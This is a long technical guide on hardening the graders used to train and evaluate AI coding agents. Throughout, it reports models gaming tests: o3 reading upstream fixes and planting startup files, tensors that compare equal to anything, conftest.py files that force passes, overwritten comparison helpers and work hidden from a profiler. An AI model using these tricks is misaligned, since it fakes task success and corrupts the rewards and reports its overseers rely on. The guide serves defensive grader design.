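A grader that installs packages for every rollout depends on the network each time. If a download fails and the grader treats the error as a failed test, an honest solution gets a reward of 0. Suppose four of eight rollouts on a task are correct, so each correct one should have an advantage of +0.5. If a network error turns one of them into a failure, the mean reward drops to 0.375 and that rollout gets an advantage of −0.375, so training makes a correct solution less likely.

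The grader should therefore record infrastructure failures separately and retry them, but it can't excuse every error, or a submission could avoid a 0 by crashing the grader. A workable rule is to install everything and run a short test of the environment before copying in the submission. If an error occurs before the submission is copied in, the infrastructure is at fault and the builder can retry. Later errors count against the submission unless the machine itself has failed.

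A reinstall can fail permanently if a maintainer deletes a release from PyPI, because an exact version pin then refers to a file that no longer exists. Yanking, a milder way to withdraw a release, hides it from ordinary searches, but pip will still install it if the requirements name that exact version.

A local package store avoids both problems. The builder downloads the archives once and installs from that directory afterwards:

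```
pip download --require-hashes --no-deps --only-binary :all: \
    -r requirements.txt -d wheels/

pip install --no-index --find-links wheels/ \
    --require-hashes --no-deps -r requirements.txt
```

The first command must run on the same kind of system as the grader, because many wheels work only on one platform. `--no-index` stops pip from contacting PyPI, so the grader can run without a network. The hash pins still detect a damaged or altered store.

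It's simpler still to install the packages when building the grading image, so nothing needs installing later. The builder should refer to the image by its digest and not by a tag such as `latest`, because someone can move a tag to a different image. Rerunning the build script isn't equivalent to reusing the image, since it may pick up newer system packages. The digest doesn't fix the processor or the GPU driver, however, so a numerical closeness test can still give different results on different hardware.

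Even a fixed image can stop working as a grader, because a test may contain a certificate that expires or depend on the current date. Zhao and colleagues run the reference fix repeatedly when they build their tasks, and drop tasks whose tests give inconsistent results or have stopped working over time. Running the reference fix periodically during training would catch tests that break later.

### Tasks that end with a running system

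Copying files works badly when the result is a running server, a configured database or a set of installed system packages. Saving the agent's whole container as a new image would preserve the result, but also every altered package.

Often the builder can change what the agent hands in. The agent submits the server's source code, configuration and start command instead of leaving a server running, and the grader starts the server in the fresh container. The migration tasks in *Multi-step SWE* work like this. When an agent has to move an application to a newer version of Rails, a web framework, the grader starts the application and queries it for the Rails version in use, so editing the version number in a configuration file isn't enough to pass.

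If the agent's work is too spread out to copy, the builder can leave the agent's container running and put the tests in a second container that connects over the network. The agent then can't reach the comparison functions, but it can still change the system under test, so it could replace the real server with a program that returns the expected answers. The tests therefore have to make requests that such a program couldn't predict.

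### Package access and published fixes

Grading in a fresh container doesn't affect what the agent can learn during the rollout. CAISI, a US government centre that evaluates AI systems, reported in 2025 that it had given agents internet access on SWE-bench Verified so they could install dependencies. Some used that access to read newer versions of the libraries they were supposed to repair. OpenAI's o3 looked up code on GitHub, or installed the latest release with pip and read its source.

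CAISI tested five models, giving each one attempt at each of 498 tasks, and found two successful cases, both by o3 (0.4% of o3's attempts). CAISI used a language model to search the transcripts and had people confirm what it found, so the search may have missed some cases.

The same review found that o3 came much closer to dependency tampering in some attempts, when it tried to make the tests import a newer installed version of the library instead of the code it was supposed to fix, for example by adding a `sitecustomize.py` file. This never succeeded, which CAISI attributes to the scoring system restoring the tests before grading. It is rare direct evidence that an agent will use Python's startup files against a grader without being asked to cheat.

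The builder can also reduce the leaks by letting the agent install from a local package store that contains only releases from before the fix, and closing the rest of the network. In *Multi-step SWE*, one agent working on an encryption library built an official test program from such a store and used it to find bugs in its own code. The builder has to check the store for the repaired project, including copies inside other packages. For instance, pip contains copies of several libraries it depends on.

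## Vendored libraries and lockfiles that travel with the submission

A fresh grading container starts with genuine packages, but the builder then copies the agent's work into it. If that work includes third-party code or settings, the agent still controls part of what the tests load. In the formula r = G(s, T, L), part of the library state L then comes from the submission s.

Replaying only a source patch doesn't prevent this. The method that Zhao and colleagues use keeps out changes to site-packages, but the patch can change almost any text file in the repository, including these:

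| Kind of file | Examples | When it affects the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Vendored library | `vendor/`, `project/_vendor/` | when the project or a test imports it |
| Lockfile | `requirements.txt`, `package-lock.json`, `Cargo.lock`, `go.sum` | when the grader installs packages |
| Installer or build settings | `setup.py`, `go.mod`, `.cargo/config.toml` | during installation or a rebuild |
| Test-runner configuration | `conftest.py`, `pyproject.toml` | when the test runner starts |

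Lockfiles and installer settings have no effect if the grading image already contains every package and the grader doesn't install or rebuild anything after the submission arrives. Vendored code and test configuration can affect the result either way.

### A matching hash for the wrong archive

Suppose the grading script copies the repository into a fresh container and runs pip in hash-checking mode on the repository's `requirements.txt`. The agent has made its own archive of the `checks` package, in which `assert_equal` never raises an error. It has also changed the source and digest in the `checks` entry to match the new archive.

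| Entry for `checks` | Builder's lockfile | Submitted lockfile |
|---|---|---|
| Version | 1.4.0 | 1.4.0 |
| Source | PyPI | the agent's archive |
| Recorded digest | `7d1f...` | `e90c...` |
| Digest of the archive pip fetches | `7d1f...` | `e90c...` |
| Result of the hash check | match | match |

pip installs the altered helper, and the test accepts 41 where it expects 42. The container was clean, hash checking was on, and the log shows no error.

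A hash pin only ties an archive to the digest in the lockfile, so it offers no protection if the agent can edit the lockfile. Zhao and colleagues strip binary sections from each patch, which would remove an archive stored in the repository and make the installation fail. An archive on another server would still be installed unless the grading container had no network access.

Wrong hashes can also get into a lockfile without an agent. Go versions 1.26.3 and 1.25.10 fixed a flaw that let a malicious proxy (a server that supplies modules) serve altered code. The `go` command then recorded the altered module's hash in the project's `go.sum`, which it relies on to be accurate. Go's developers told anyone who had used an untrusted proxy to delete `go.sum`, regenerate it and verify the modules.

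### Installing from the grader's own lockfile

The simplest remedy is for the grader to ignore the submitted lockfile. The builder keeps a copy of the original outside the repository, for example at `/grader/requirements.txt`, and installs from it before copying in any of the agent's files. This suits most bug fixes, which don't change dependencies.

If a submission does need a different package, the builder can compare each submitted entry with a list of approved ones:

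```python
def check_entry(entry, approved):
    known = approved.get((entry.name, entry.version))
    if known is None:
        return "package or version not approved"
    if entry.source != known.source:
        return "source not approved"
    if not entry.digests or not entry.digests <= known.digests:
        return "digest not approved"
    return None
```

The digests here are sets, and the last condition requires every submitted digest to be on the approved list. Checking only that the genuine digest is present wouldn't be enough, because pip accepts a package that matches any listed digest, and the agent could add its own.

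The builder should collect the approved digests on a machine that the agent has never used. After the check, it's safer to write a new lockfile from the approved data than to install from the submitted one. A requirements file can also contain options, such as the address of another package index, and a checker that reads only the package entries would miss them.

Some existing tools check less than this. Snyk's *Why npm lockfiles can be a security blindspot for injecting malicious modules* recommends checking, at minimum, that every package comes over HTTPS and from a trusted source. It uses `lockfile-lint`, which can also check that a package's address matches its name and that its digest is a SHA-512 hash, according to npm's *lockfile lint*. An altered archive also has a valid SHA-512 hash, so only a comparison with approved digests would catch it. Before version 5.9.2 of the underlying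 library, an attacker could also get past the address check by extending the package name, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-4759* (2025).

Regenerating the lockfile and comparing it with the submitted one isn't a reliable way to detect tampering either. In *ReSolVer*, a poster of preliminary results, Lindquist tried this on 100 npm projects that had published both a list of requirements and a lockfile. Running `npm install` from the requirements produced a different lockfile for 97 projects and an error for the other three. Newer releases probably explain many of the differences. A grader that treated any difference as tampering would reject nearly every honest submission.

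### Settings that redirect an installation

A submitted setting can change where the code comes from even when the lockfile is right. Cargo, Rust's package manager, reads the project file `.cargo/config.toml`, which can replace the public registry with another server or a local directory. Rust's *Source Replacement* explains that Cargo assumes the code in both places is exactly the same. The grader's own `Cargo.lock` contains the genuine archive's checksum, so it would still expose a substituted archive, but not edits to files in an unpacked local directory.

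In Go, a `replace` line in `go.mod` can redirect a module to a local directory, and `go.sum` contains no hash for the code there. The builder can find such lines by running `go list -m all`, which prints the replacement after an arrow, as in this example from Go's module reference:

```
golang.org/x/text v0.3.0 => /tmp/text
```

The safest policy is to restore these files from the base revision unless the task requires changing them. If it does, the builder can compare the old and new settings one by one. For Go, `go mod edit -json` prints `go.mod` as JSON, which a script can read.

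Python projects may have their own installation script. PyPA warns that running `python setup.py install` downloads any dependency missing from the requirements file without checking it. A grader that has installed pinned packages could add unchecked ones by running this command, even if the agent did nothing wrong.

### Vendored libraries

Edits to vendored code appear in the submitted patch, unlike edits to site-packages. But nobody reads the patches from thousands of rollouts, and an automatic grader runs whatever they contain. If the project keeps `checks` in its own source tree and the tests import it from there, changing one line in that copy has the same effect as changing the installed package.

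For most tasks, the builder should use the vendored code from the base revision. With a patch, this only requires leaving those paths out:

```
git apply --exclude='vendor/*' submission.patch
```

If the builder copies whole files instead, the grading script can delete the submitted directory and restore the one from the image. It shouldn't do this by running Git in a repository copied from the agent, because hooks and settings in a submitted `.git` directory can make Git run other programs.

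If a task asks the agent to update a vendored library, the builder can't use the old copy for comparison. The builder can instead download the upstream release on a clean machine, verify the archive's digest and compare its files with the submitted ones. Maintainers often trim or patch the libraries they copy, so even an untouched copy may differ from the release. If the builder records those differences at the base revision, they only need to look for new ones.

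Edits to a vendored library's code, as opposed to a complete update, are acceptable only if the task concerns that library. As a guide, the builder can allow changes to the vendored files that the reference fix touches. This will sometimes reject a working solution, for instance when the agent fixes a bug inside the library that the maintainers worked around elsewhere. That seems reasonable, because the next update of the library would overwrite the agent's fix anyway. The builder should state in the task description that vendored code is off limits, so that an honest agent doesn't waste its attempt.

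### What Go and Cargo check in vendored code

Go keeps vendored modules in a `vendor` directory, with a `modules.txt` file that lists their versions. VictoriaMetrics' *Vendoring, or go mod vendor* explains that Go uses this file to confirm that the vendored versions match those in `go.mod`. Go's source code shows that a mismatch stops the build with an error. The check compares only names and versions, so an edited source file passes.

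The command `go mod verify` checks Go's download cache, not the `vendor` directory, so it doesn't detect changes to vendored code. Developers have long asked in Go's issue tracker for a check that does. One obstacle they discuss is that `vendor` omits many files the build doesn't need, so it can't be compared with the digest in `go.sum`, which covers the whole module. Some projects, including Kubernetes, have their own scripts to check vendored code.

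AlgoMaster, a programming tutorial site, suggests running `go mod verify` before creating the `vendor` directory. A builder can extend this into a check of the submitted copy:

```
go mod verify
go mod vendor -o /tmp/vendor
diff -r /tmp/vendor /submission/vendor
```

These commands should run on a clean machine with the builder's `go.mod` and `go.sum`. A `replace` line in the submitted `go.mod` could make Go copy the altered code into `/tmp/vendor` too, so the two directories would match. Alternatively, the grader can build with `-mod=readonly`, which makes Go ignore the `vendor` directory and use modules from its cache.

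Cargo goes further and refuses to build if a vendored file doesn't match its recorded checksum. Deleting the checksum file doesn't get around this. According to a comment in Rust's source code, a package without one makes the entire directory fail to load.

Rust's documentation describes the checksums for vendored files as protection against "accidental modifications", and an agent can usually edit them along with the code. Packagers sometimes edit both to patch a vendored library. `Cargo.lock` doesn't expose the change, because its checksum covers the original archive, which Cargo can't reconstruct from the unpacked files.

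According to Rust's *cargo-vendor(1)*, developers who want to modify a dependency should declare the change in a `[patch]` section or point to a local copy. An honest change made this way is easy to find because it appears in the project's settings. The page also describes `--locked`, which makes Cargo stop if `Cargo.lock` is missing or needs to change. This check is useful when the grader supplies `Cargo.lock`, but if the agent submits the file, passing the check shows only that the agent kept its own files consistent.

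### Nine lines of test configuration

Test-runner configuration can change a verdict without altering any library. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, the paper that introduced the auditing tool BenchJack, demonstrates this on SWE-bench with a nine-line `conftest.py`. The file registers a function that changes every test's reported outcome to a pass. A patch that includes this file passes almost every task in the benchmark without fixing anything.

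The builder can prevent this by removing every `conftest.py` that the agent added and restoring the ones it changed. The builder has to do this after applying the patch and before adding the hidden tests, which may include their own `conftest.py`.

Restoring `pyproject.toml` is riskier because many projects keep their pytest settings, dependencies and build instructions together in that file. The grader can leave it alone and use its own pytest configuration file, as in the launcher shown earlier.

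### Writing an output list

If the builder copies files instead of applying a patch, the output list determines what the agent can bring into the grading container. In the format that Zeng and colleagues use, it is a list of paths in the task's settings:

```toml
artifacts = [
    "/app/procmgr.py",
]
```

In one SETA task, the agent has to repair a program that starts and stops worker processes. The task's output list, which names the files taken from the submission for grading, originally included everything in `/app/`. After a successful attack, the model that repaired the graders cut the list to the one file the agent was supposed to fix, so the worker scripts came from the image instead. A later submission still rewrote one of those scripts while the tests were running, because an output list controls only which files are present when grading starts. The team's pipeline eventually made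 the scripts read-only for the account that ran the submission.

A builder can draw up a list in this order:

1. Write down the files that the task asks the agent to produce.
2. Search the tests for every path they open or import, and add those that the agent has to supply.
3. Remove anything the image can supply. Zeng and colleagues specifically warn against listing an interpreter, a shared library, a package directory or a build tool, because the grader would then use the agent's copy.
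4. Make sure that no listed path overlaps with the tests, their expected outputs or the reward file.
5. Reject symbolic links that point outside the listed paths.
6. Run several honest solutions through the grader, preferably ones that organize their files differently.

A broad list is more convenient but allows more tampering. In the Astropy task, copying all of `/app/` let an attacker's test files replace the genuine ones, even though the tests ran in a fresh container. The repaired version copies only the file containing the function to be fixed, and the grader supplies its own tests.

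Zeng and colleagues measured how much the list matters by repeating their repair process with the list frozen. The repairing model could still rewrite the tests but couldn't change which paths crossed over. Claude Opus 5 then attacked both sets of environments, as in the earlier Terminal Bench tests:

| Share of attempts that succeeded | List repaired | List frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Honest solves | 91.2% | 93.8% |
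| Cheating, no hints | 12.1% | 24.2% |
| Cheating, with eight known attacks | 5.2% | 14.1% |
| Cheating, with the grader's source | 63.1% | 86.6% |

Separation alone had left the last of these rates at 96.1%, so repairing the tests without the list reduced it by only 9.5 percentage points. The frozen lists were the deliberately broad ones the team started with, so the experiment doesn't show how well a careful handwritten list would have worked. It suggests that rewriting tests is of limited use while the agent can submit nearly anything.

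The repaired lists may have caused some honest solutions to fail. The difference in the first row is eight attempts out of 306, which could easily be chance, but it is in the direction expected if a narrow list sometimes leaves out a file that honest work needs.

This happened during the repair of `pytorch-model-cli`, a task in which the agent writes a command-line image classifier. The repairing model had replaced `/app/` with a list of the expected output files, and all 11 stored solutions still passed. Then a model solved the task from scratch, and its program depended on `/app/cli_tool.py`, which wasn't on the list. The program worked where the agent had written it but failed in the grading container.

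The pipeline rejected the narrower list, and on the next try the repairing model added the missing file. The stored solutions and another fresh one then passed. The honest solve rate was about the same (91.5%) when the team ran the whole process without the fresh-solution check, so such failures may be uncommon. But in training, even one such list would repeatedly penalize a correct approach to the task.

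In repository tasks, a fix may need a new module almost anywhere, so a list of individual files to copy is usually too narrow. Copying the project's source directories, without vendored code, tests, lockfiles or test configuration, works better. The builder can also tell the agent which paths the grader will receive, which reveals little about the tests and prevents honest agents from putting a necessary file in the wrong place.

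### Tasks that ask for a dependency change

Some tasks require the agent to change dependencies, for example by upgrading a library to a new major version. Restoring the old lockfile would undo the work, but installing the submitted one in the grader's environment could replace the test runner or a comparison function.

For these tasks, the product should run in the submitted environment, and the grader should evaluate it from its own. The builder checks the submitted lockfile against approved sources and digests, then installs from it into a separate environment, such as `/product`. The product runs there as its own process, under an account that can't write to the grader's files, and the tests in `/grader` check its output.

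Suppose an altered copy of `checks` reaches `/product` anyway and the program still prints 41. The grader uses its own copy of `checks` to compare 41 with 42, and assigns 0. If another agent upgrades to a genuine new release and its program prints 42, the grader assigns 1, even if that release wouldn't work with the grader's own packages.

A fake library in `/product` could still supply a stored answer, so the tests here also need unpredictable inputs. To confirm the upgrade, the builder should check the digest of the installed archive, not the version number the program prints.

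## Comparison functions that run beside the submitted code

A submission that the tests import can change the test runner or the comparison function in memory while every file on disk keeps the right digest. This is possible even if the grader has its own container and read-only packages, and the output list contains a single file.

### Two ways past a genuine helper

In the earlier example, `answer()` returns 41 and the test expects 42. This time the installed `assert_equal` is genuine, but the submission can still make it accept the wrong value.

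The submission can replace the comparison function in memory. Python lets any code in a process assign a new value to almost any name in a loaded module, so the submission can swap `assert_equal` for a function that does nothing. Importing the helper before the submission doesn't reliably prevent this. Python code can also inspect the call stack, the chain of functions waiting for it to finish, and reach the test's variables from there.

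A submission can also defeat the comparison without changing the helper, by returning an object that compares equal to anything. Python evaluates `a == b` by calling a comparison method from the class of one of the objects. If the submission defines that class, the method can always return true. Putting the expected value first, as in `42 == answer()`, doesn't help, because the integer type has no rule for an unfamiliar class and Python falls back on the object's own method.

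METR recorded a case of this in which o3 had to write a fast GPU kernel. It returned a modified PyTorch tensor (a multidimensional array) with the right shape, data type and device, so it passed the grader's basic checks. The tensor's equality operation reported a match for every element. The submission also looked extremely fast because it had skipped the computation.

A grader could try to expose such objects by first comparing them with a value known to be wrong. But an object with hidden state can give different results when the same comparison is repeated, so it could compare as unequal in this check and then as equal in the real test. An anti-cheating policy in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) also prohibits objects of this kind.

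Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained four open-weight models on programming-contest problems, with most of the reward coming from an ordinary pytest run. In one setting, the prompt described three ways to cheat: using objects that compare equal to anything, exiting with a success status before pytest records a failure, and adding a `conftest.py` that rewrites test results. The pytest pass rate rose during training, while the pass rate on a stricter evaluator stayed near zero. Prompts that prohibited cheating delayed and reduced it but didn't prevent it.

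The models mostly cheated by exiting early, so the experiment provides little evidence about how often a policy would choose false equality. It does suggest why EleutherAI's small models failed to learn reward hacking from training alone. The models here were similar in size, at 7 to 14 billion parameters, but had already been exposed to information about the exploits.

### The Astropy case

The fullest record of attacks on a comparison function comes from Zeng and colleagues. The task was to fix how Astropy works out which outputs of a nested model depend on which inputs. After the repair described earlier, which cut the output list to one file and added the grader's own regression tests, a model went on attacking and repairing the grader in turn:

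1. The attacker replaced NumPy's assertion helper with a function that does nothing, so the regression tests could no longer fail on a wrong result.
2. The repair added an independent comparison helper that didn't come from NumPy.
3. The next submission inspected its caller, found the new helper and overwrote it.
4. The repair removed the helper and wrote the checks directly into the tests.
5. Later attacks stopped targeting the comparison. They fabricated answers for the particular test cases, skipped tests, or ended the process early.
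6. Further repairs checked correctness independently and required every test to run to completion.

For comparison, the team also collected attacks on the original grader in its separate container and had a model repair it only once. This repair also added regression tests, but the tests still used NumPy's assertion helpers. Claude Opus 5, which could see the grader's source, beat this version in 3 of 3 attempts and the repeatedly repaired version in 0 of 3.

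Three attempts aren't many, since an attacker that succeeds half the time would fail all three one time in eight. Still, the two versions differ in a way that explains the result, because the first attack in the sequence works on only one of them.

Writing the checks into the test removes an easy target for tampering, but the test still shares a process with the submission. An inline `==` calls the returned object's own equality method, and the submission can end the process. A grader that runs this way needs a defense against each of these tricks.

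### Checks inside the shared process

Some graders try to anticipate such tampering. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), NVIDIA's benchmark of GPU kernels, accepts an output only if its type is exactly PyTorch's tensor, which excludes modified versions like the one o3 returned. This check also stops submissions from delaying their computation until the grader compares the output, after the timer has stopped. The grader also checks the memory addresses of critical timing functions before and after each run to see whether the submission has replaced them.

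These checks add little overhead and block known attacks, so they are worth adding when the builder can't separate the processes. But the submission can reach them, just as it can reach an integrity check on KernelBench's timer. The exact-type rule can also reject honest work, since PyTorch has its own tensor subclasses.

*SOL-ExecBench* and *KernelZero* (2026), a training system for kernel-writing models, both run each submission in a dedicated subprocess. *CANN Bench* (2026), a benchmark for another kind of AI chip, starts a new subprocess for each operation. A subprocess keeps one submission from affecting the next, but it protects the comparison only if the comparison runs in a different process. *SOL-ExecBench* sends the reference outputs to the worker process that runs the submission, so the submission could access the correct answers.

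### Moving the comparison out

The sound design keeps submitted code out of the process that decides the result:

1. The grader chooses the inputs and computes the expected outputs. It stores them in its own memory or in files that only its account can read.
2. It starts a worker process under an unprivileged account, with limits on time and memory. The account must differ from the grader's, because Linux may let one process alter the memory of another that belongs to the same account.
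3. It sends the worker the inputs and nothing else.
4. The worker imports the submission, calls it, and writes the result as plain data in a format that the grader has fixed in advance.
5. The grader reads no more than the expected number of bytes, plus one to detect an overlong result.
6. It stops the worker and every other process under that account.
7. It compares the data with the expected output. A missing result, a timeout or a wrong length counts as a failure.

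The submission can still alter anything in the worker, including the code that writes the result, but doing so does not help it pass. It can send only bytes, which pass only if they encode the right answer. An early exit produces no answer, so it fails.

The code that computes expected outputs needs the same protection as the outputs. In a SETA task on device discovery, Zeng and colleagues found a submission that called the grader's answer function.

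Sending objects between processes with Python's standard `multiprocessing` module would undo the separation, because the module converts them to bytes in a format called pickle, and reading a pickle can run code. Reading one can also rebuild an object from a class that the submission defined, so an object whose equality check always returns true could reappear inside the grader. The result should therefore be sent as raw numbers or plain text.

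Hu and colleagues use a simple version of this design as their stricter evaluator. It loads the solution in an isolated subprocess without pytest, calls the required function directly and compares the result with the expected output as text. This setup blocks all three cheating methods in their study. The evaluator can also fail submissions for reasons unrelated to cheating, so they count a submission as a hack only if it passes pytest, fails the stricter evaluator and contains one of the known methods.

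### A comparison in 15 lines

The function below belongs in the grader's process. It assumes that the worker sends one line of text with the data type and shape of its result, followed by the raw values.

```python
import numpy as np

def matches(message, expected, rtol, atol):
    if not np.isfinite(expected).all():
        raise ValueError("expected values must be finite")
    header = f"{expected.dtype.str} {expected.shape}\n".encode()
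    if len(message) != len(header) + expected.nbytes:
        return False
    if not message.startswith(header):
        return False
    actual = np.frombuffer(message, expected.dtype, offset=len(header))
    actual = actual.reshape(expected.shape)
    if not np.isfinite(actual).all():
        return False
    limit = atol + rtol * np.abs(expected)
    return bool(np.all(np.abs(actual - expected) <= limit))
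```

The grader builds the header it expects and requires the worker's header to match it byte for byte. This checks the result's type and shape, and the grader never has to interpret the worker's description of them. Without the header, the grader could not distinguish a 2 × 3 array from a 3 × 2 array with the same six values.

NumPy marks a missing or undefined number as NaN, and every ordering comparison with NaN is false. A grader that rejects a result only when the error is greater than the limit would therefore accept NaN. The function instead requires the error to be within the limit, and it also rejects NaN and infinity explicitly. It rejects an infinite expected value because that would make the limit infinite and let any finite number pass.

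For `answer()`, the expected array holds the single value 42. With both tolerances at 0.01, the setting in *KernelZero*, the limit is

0.01 + 0.01 × 42 = 0.43

The submission's 41 differs from the expected 42 by 1, so it fails. If the relative tolerance were 3% and the absolute tolerance zero, the limit would be 1.26 and 41 would pass without any tampering. With an absolute tolerance of 0.01, an array of zeros also matches any expected output whose values are all smaller than 0.01 in magnitude. *SOL-ExecBench* has a separate rule against all-zero outputs for nontrivial problems.

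To choose its tolerances, *SOL-ExecBench* runs the reference repeatedly on random inputs, measures how much absolute tolerance the reference needs, and multiplies that by 1.25. It also sets the share of elements that must match. Tolerances suit floating-point numbers, because correct programs can give slightly different results when they add values in a different order. Integers, text and true/false values should match exactly.

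Errors that are each within tolerance can add up. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026), a benchmark built from changes to real AI frameworks, describes a generated kernel that passed every unit test but lowered a language model's accuracy on mathematics problems because small errors accumulated over many layers and steps. The acceptable error depends on the model that uses the kernel, so testing the kernel alone can't determine it.

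Even an untouched comparison function can pass an incorrect kernel if the test inputs are poor. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a kernel that GPT-5.5 wrote for ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. KernelBench's random inputs contained no negative numbers, so the kernel passed by returning its input unchanged, with a recorded 374-fold speedup. The paper's hidden tests also negate the inputs and scale them up and down, which catches this shortcut.

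### Where separation is hard

The design works best for functions that turn data into data. Many repository tests examine something else.

A test may check internal behaviour, such as a private attribute or how often one function calls another. The grader can't see either from another process. The worker could report them, but the submission could falsify the report, so the builder should test a visible consequence where there is one. In the Astropy task, the result is a small array of true/false values, which is easy to send. The inputs are model objects, so the grader would send a short description that the worker could use to build them.

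**Exceptions.** Some tests require a function to raise a particular error. The worker can catch the error and send the grader its name, chosen from a fixed list. A submission could guess the right name from so few options, so the grader should mix valid and invalid inputs in an unpredictable order. Even then, a correct reply doesn't prove that the function raised the error, because altered worker code could send the name itself.

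A separate process cannot directly check whether a function returns the same object twice or modifies its argument in place. The worker can change one returned object and send back the other, but it does this in the same process as the submitted code, so the result could be false. For a few tests like this, the builder may have to keep an in-process check and accept weaker protection.

Copying large tensors between the grader and the worker takes time. At an assumed 4 GiB per second, an 8 GiB input takes 2 seconds to send, and 60 calls with new inputs take two minutes. Sending a random seed is faster, because the worker and the grader can each generate the input from it. The grader should send a new seed for each call, or the submission could compute later answers in advance. If the output is large, the two processes can share memory, but the grader has to copy the output before checking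 it so that the submission can't change it during the check.

The grader can also check a random sample of elements. If 1% of the elements are wrong, the chance that a sample of 1,000 contains none of them is about

0.99^1000 ≈ 0.00004

A sample can easily miss a single wrong value among millions. The grader must choose which positions to check only after it has its own copy of the output, or the submission could compute just those elements.

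Submitted code can replace a clock in its own process as easily as it can replace a comparison function. *RealisticTritonBench* puts the kernel into a working AI framework and has a separate client measure the time from request to response. That time includes work on background threads, which a timer inside the process can miss. But it also includes everything else the framework does, so small improvements are harder to see, and running a whole framework for every rollout would take a lot of compute.

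If the score is a ratio of running times, the reference needs protection too. KernelBench divides the reference's running time by the submission's, so slowing the reference raises the score as much as speeding up the submission does. Zhong and colleagues describe an attack that found the reference model among the objects in the shared process and made it do useless work before each timed call. The grader reported a 93,862-fold speedup. The reference should therefore run in a process that the submission can't reach.

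### KernelBench's mean-reduction task

One KernelBench task asks for a faster GPU kernel that averages a very large array along one dimension. Zeng and colleagues had already moved the timing to a profiler outside the submission's process, but the grader still had to run the submitted kernel. Their repair process went through five rounds:

| What the submission did | How the repair stopped it |
|---|---|
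| Overwrote the saved reference outputs with zeros and returned zeros | copied only the solution file into the grading container |
| Read the saved reference outputs and returned them as its answer | ran the submission before the reference produced any outputs |
| Changed the reference program while the submission was running | ran the submission under an unprivileged account and protected the reference source |
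| Computed correctly during the correctness checks, then returned zeros during timing | checked the output of every timed call |
| Computed one correct result, then returned the stored copy in every timed call | supplied a fresh input for each call |

The first three repairs protected the reference files. The last two addressed the gap between checking a kernel and timing it, which would remain even if the comparison ran in a perfectly isolated process. The stored result passed even when every output was checked, because it was the right answer to an input that never changed. Each fresh input used about 8 GiB, so the grader had to generate them one at a time and release each before generating the next.

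After the fifth repair, the attacking model failed three times in a row and the process stopped. Claude Opus 5 later found another exploit. It moved the computation to the CPU and gave the GPU only tiny operations, so the GPU profiler recorded almost no time. The answers could be correct, so no comparison function would catch this. Measuring total elapsed time from outside, as *RealisticTritonBench* does, would include the CPU work.

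### How often attacks still succeed

The table shows how often attackers with the grader's source succeeded after the full hardening process, as a share of attempts:

| Attacker | Terminal Bench | KernelBench |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 63.1% | 81.1% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 49.3% | 62.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.2% | 44.0% |

Claude Opus 5 succeeded at least once in three attempts on 71.6% of the Terminal Bench tasks and 88.7% of the KernelBench tasks.

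These figures cover every kind of confirmed hack, including fabricated answers and work hidden from the profiler, so they aren't failure rates for comparison functions. For KernelBench, the target was a reported speedup of at least 10 times. Zeng and colleagues don't break down the successes by method, so the share that involved a comparison function is unknown.

The figures don't describe ordinary rollouts either, because the attackers were told to cheat and the tasks weren't a random sample. The Terminal Bench tasks were ones that a weaker model could both solve and hack, and the KernelBench tasks came from that benchmark's simplest level.

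Access to the source made a large difference on KernelBench. Without it, Claude Opus 5 succeeded in none of its 159 attempts on the hardened tasks, even with a list of known exploits that included replaced correctness checks and tensors with false equality. Zhong and colleagues had also reported that attackers without source access had a 0% success rate on KernelBench against an earlier version of the method. A policy in training normally can't see the source either, but it may make thousands of attempts and is rewarded for each one that works. It could find by trial and error some of what attackers with access learned from reading the code.

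## Testing the defences and handling what they catch

If a manifest skips the wrong directory or a test script starts the wrong interpreter, no error appears and the grader keeps assigning rewards. Builders therefore have to provoke failures deliberately, before training and after every change to the image. They also have to decide what to do with a rollout that a check catches.

### Checks before training

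The first check is to submit work that the builder knows is wrong. In the earlier example, the version of `answer()` that returns 41 and the unfixed project must both get a reward of 0. *Multi-step SWE* tests each new step with cases that the previous step's code fails, so an agent that changes nothing gets no reward. Another useful wrong submission is a program that always gives the most common answer. The benchmark's grader for page layout credits an element only if all its values are right, because a single fixed `display` value would be correct for most elements.

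Next, a deliberately false assertion must raise an error:

```python
def check_helper(assert_equal):
    for wrong in (41, 43, None):
        try:
            assert_equal(wrong, 42)
        except AssertionError:
            continue
        raise SystemExit("assert_equal accepted a wrong value")
```

The function contains no `assert` statements, so it still works if Python is running with `-O`. It tests the helper on disk when run before the submission loads, and the copy in memory when run again afterwards. The second result is weaker evidence, because a submission in the same process could recognize the fixed values or replace the check.

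*Multi-step SWE* has a sturdier version in its Lua task, where the agent writes the interpreter. Lua test programs report a wrong result by calling `assert`, which the agent's interpreter supplies. If that `assert` never failed, every ordinary test program would run to completion. The grader therefore includes programs that must stop with an error, and an interpreter whose `assert` never fails does not pass them.

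A pytest grader can do the same by including a test that must fail. A program outside the test process then requires that test to fail and all the others to pass. This would expose a `conftest.py` that turns every result into a pass. The test needs an ordinary name, or an attacker could recognise it and leave its result unchanged.

The expected number of tests must also run. The graders in *Multi-step SWE* enforce this and give no reward if the build fails or grading exceeds its time limit. The builder should store the expected number outside the container and count skipped tests separately, since skipping a test hides its failure.

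The last check is a harmless edit to an installed package. The builder adds a comment to `checks/__init__.py` in a running container and then submits the reference solution. The right outcome depends on the defense:

| Defense | Expected outcome |
|---|---|
| External manifest | the report lists one changed file |
| Read-only mount | the edit fails with an error |
| Fresh grading container | the grader's copy has no such comment |

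The reward can't be used to check this, because a comment doesn't affect the tests. For a fresh container, the builder has to check the file the grader loads, for instance by printing its digest. Repeating the test with an added startup file and an altered compiled copy is worthwhile, because a defence may catch one kind of change and miss another.

Each check also has to accept correct work. *Multi-step SWE* attacked its own graders and ran each new check on both the attack that prompted it and the reference solutions.

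### Grading the same work twice

During training, the builder can grade each submission once in the container the agent used and once in a fresh container. Only the second result should set the reward. The first is useful for comparison:

| Used container | Fresh container | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| pass | pass | correct work, or a trick inside the submission itself |
| pass | fail | tampering, or honest work that needs a package the agent installed |
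| fail | pass | the agent broke its environment, or a test is unreliable |
| fail | fail | a wrong solution |

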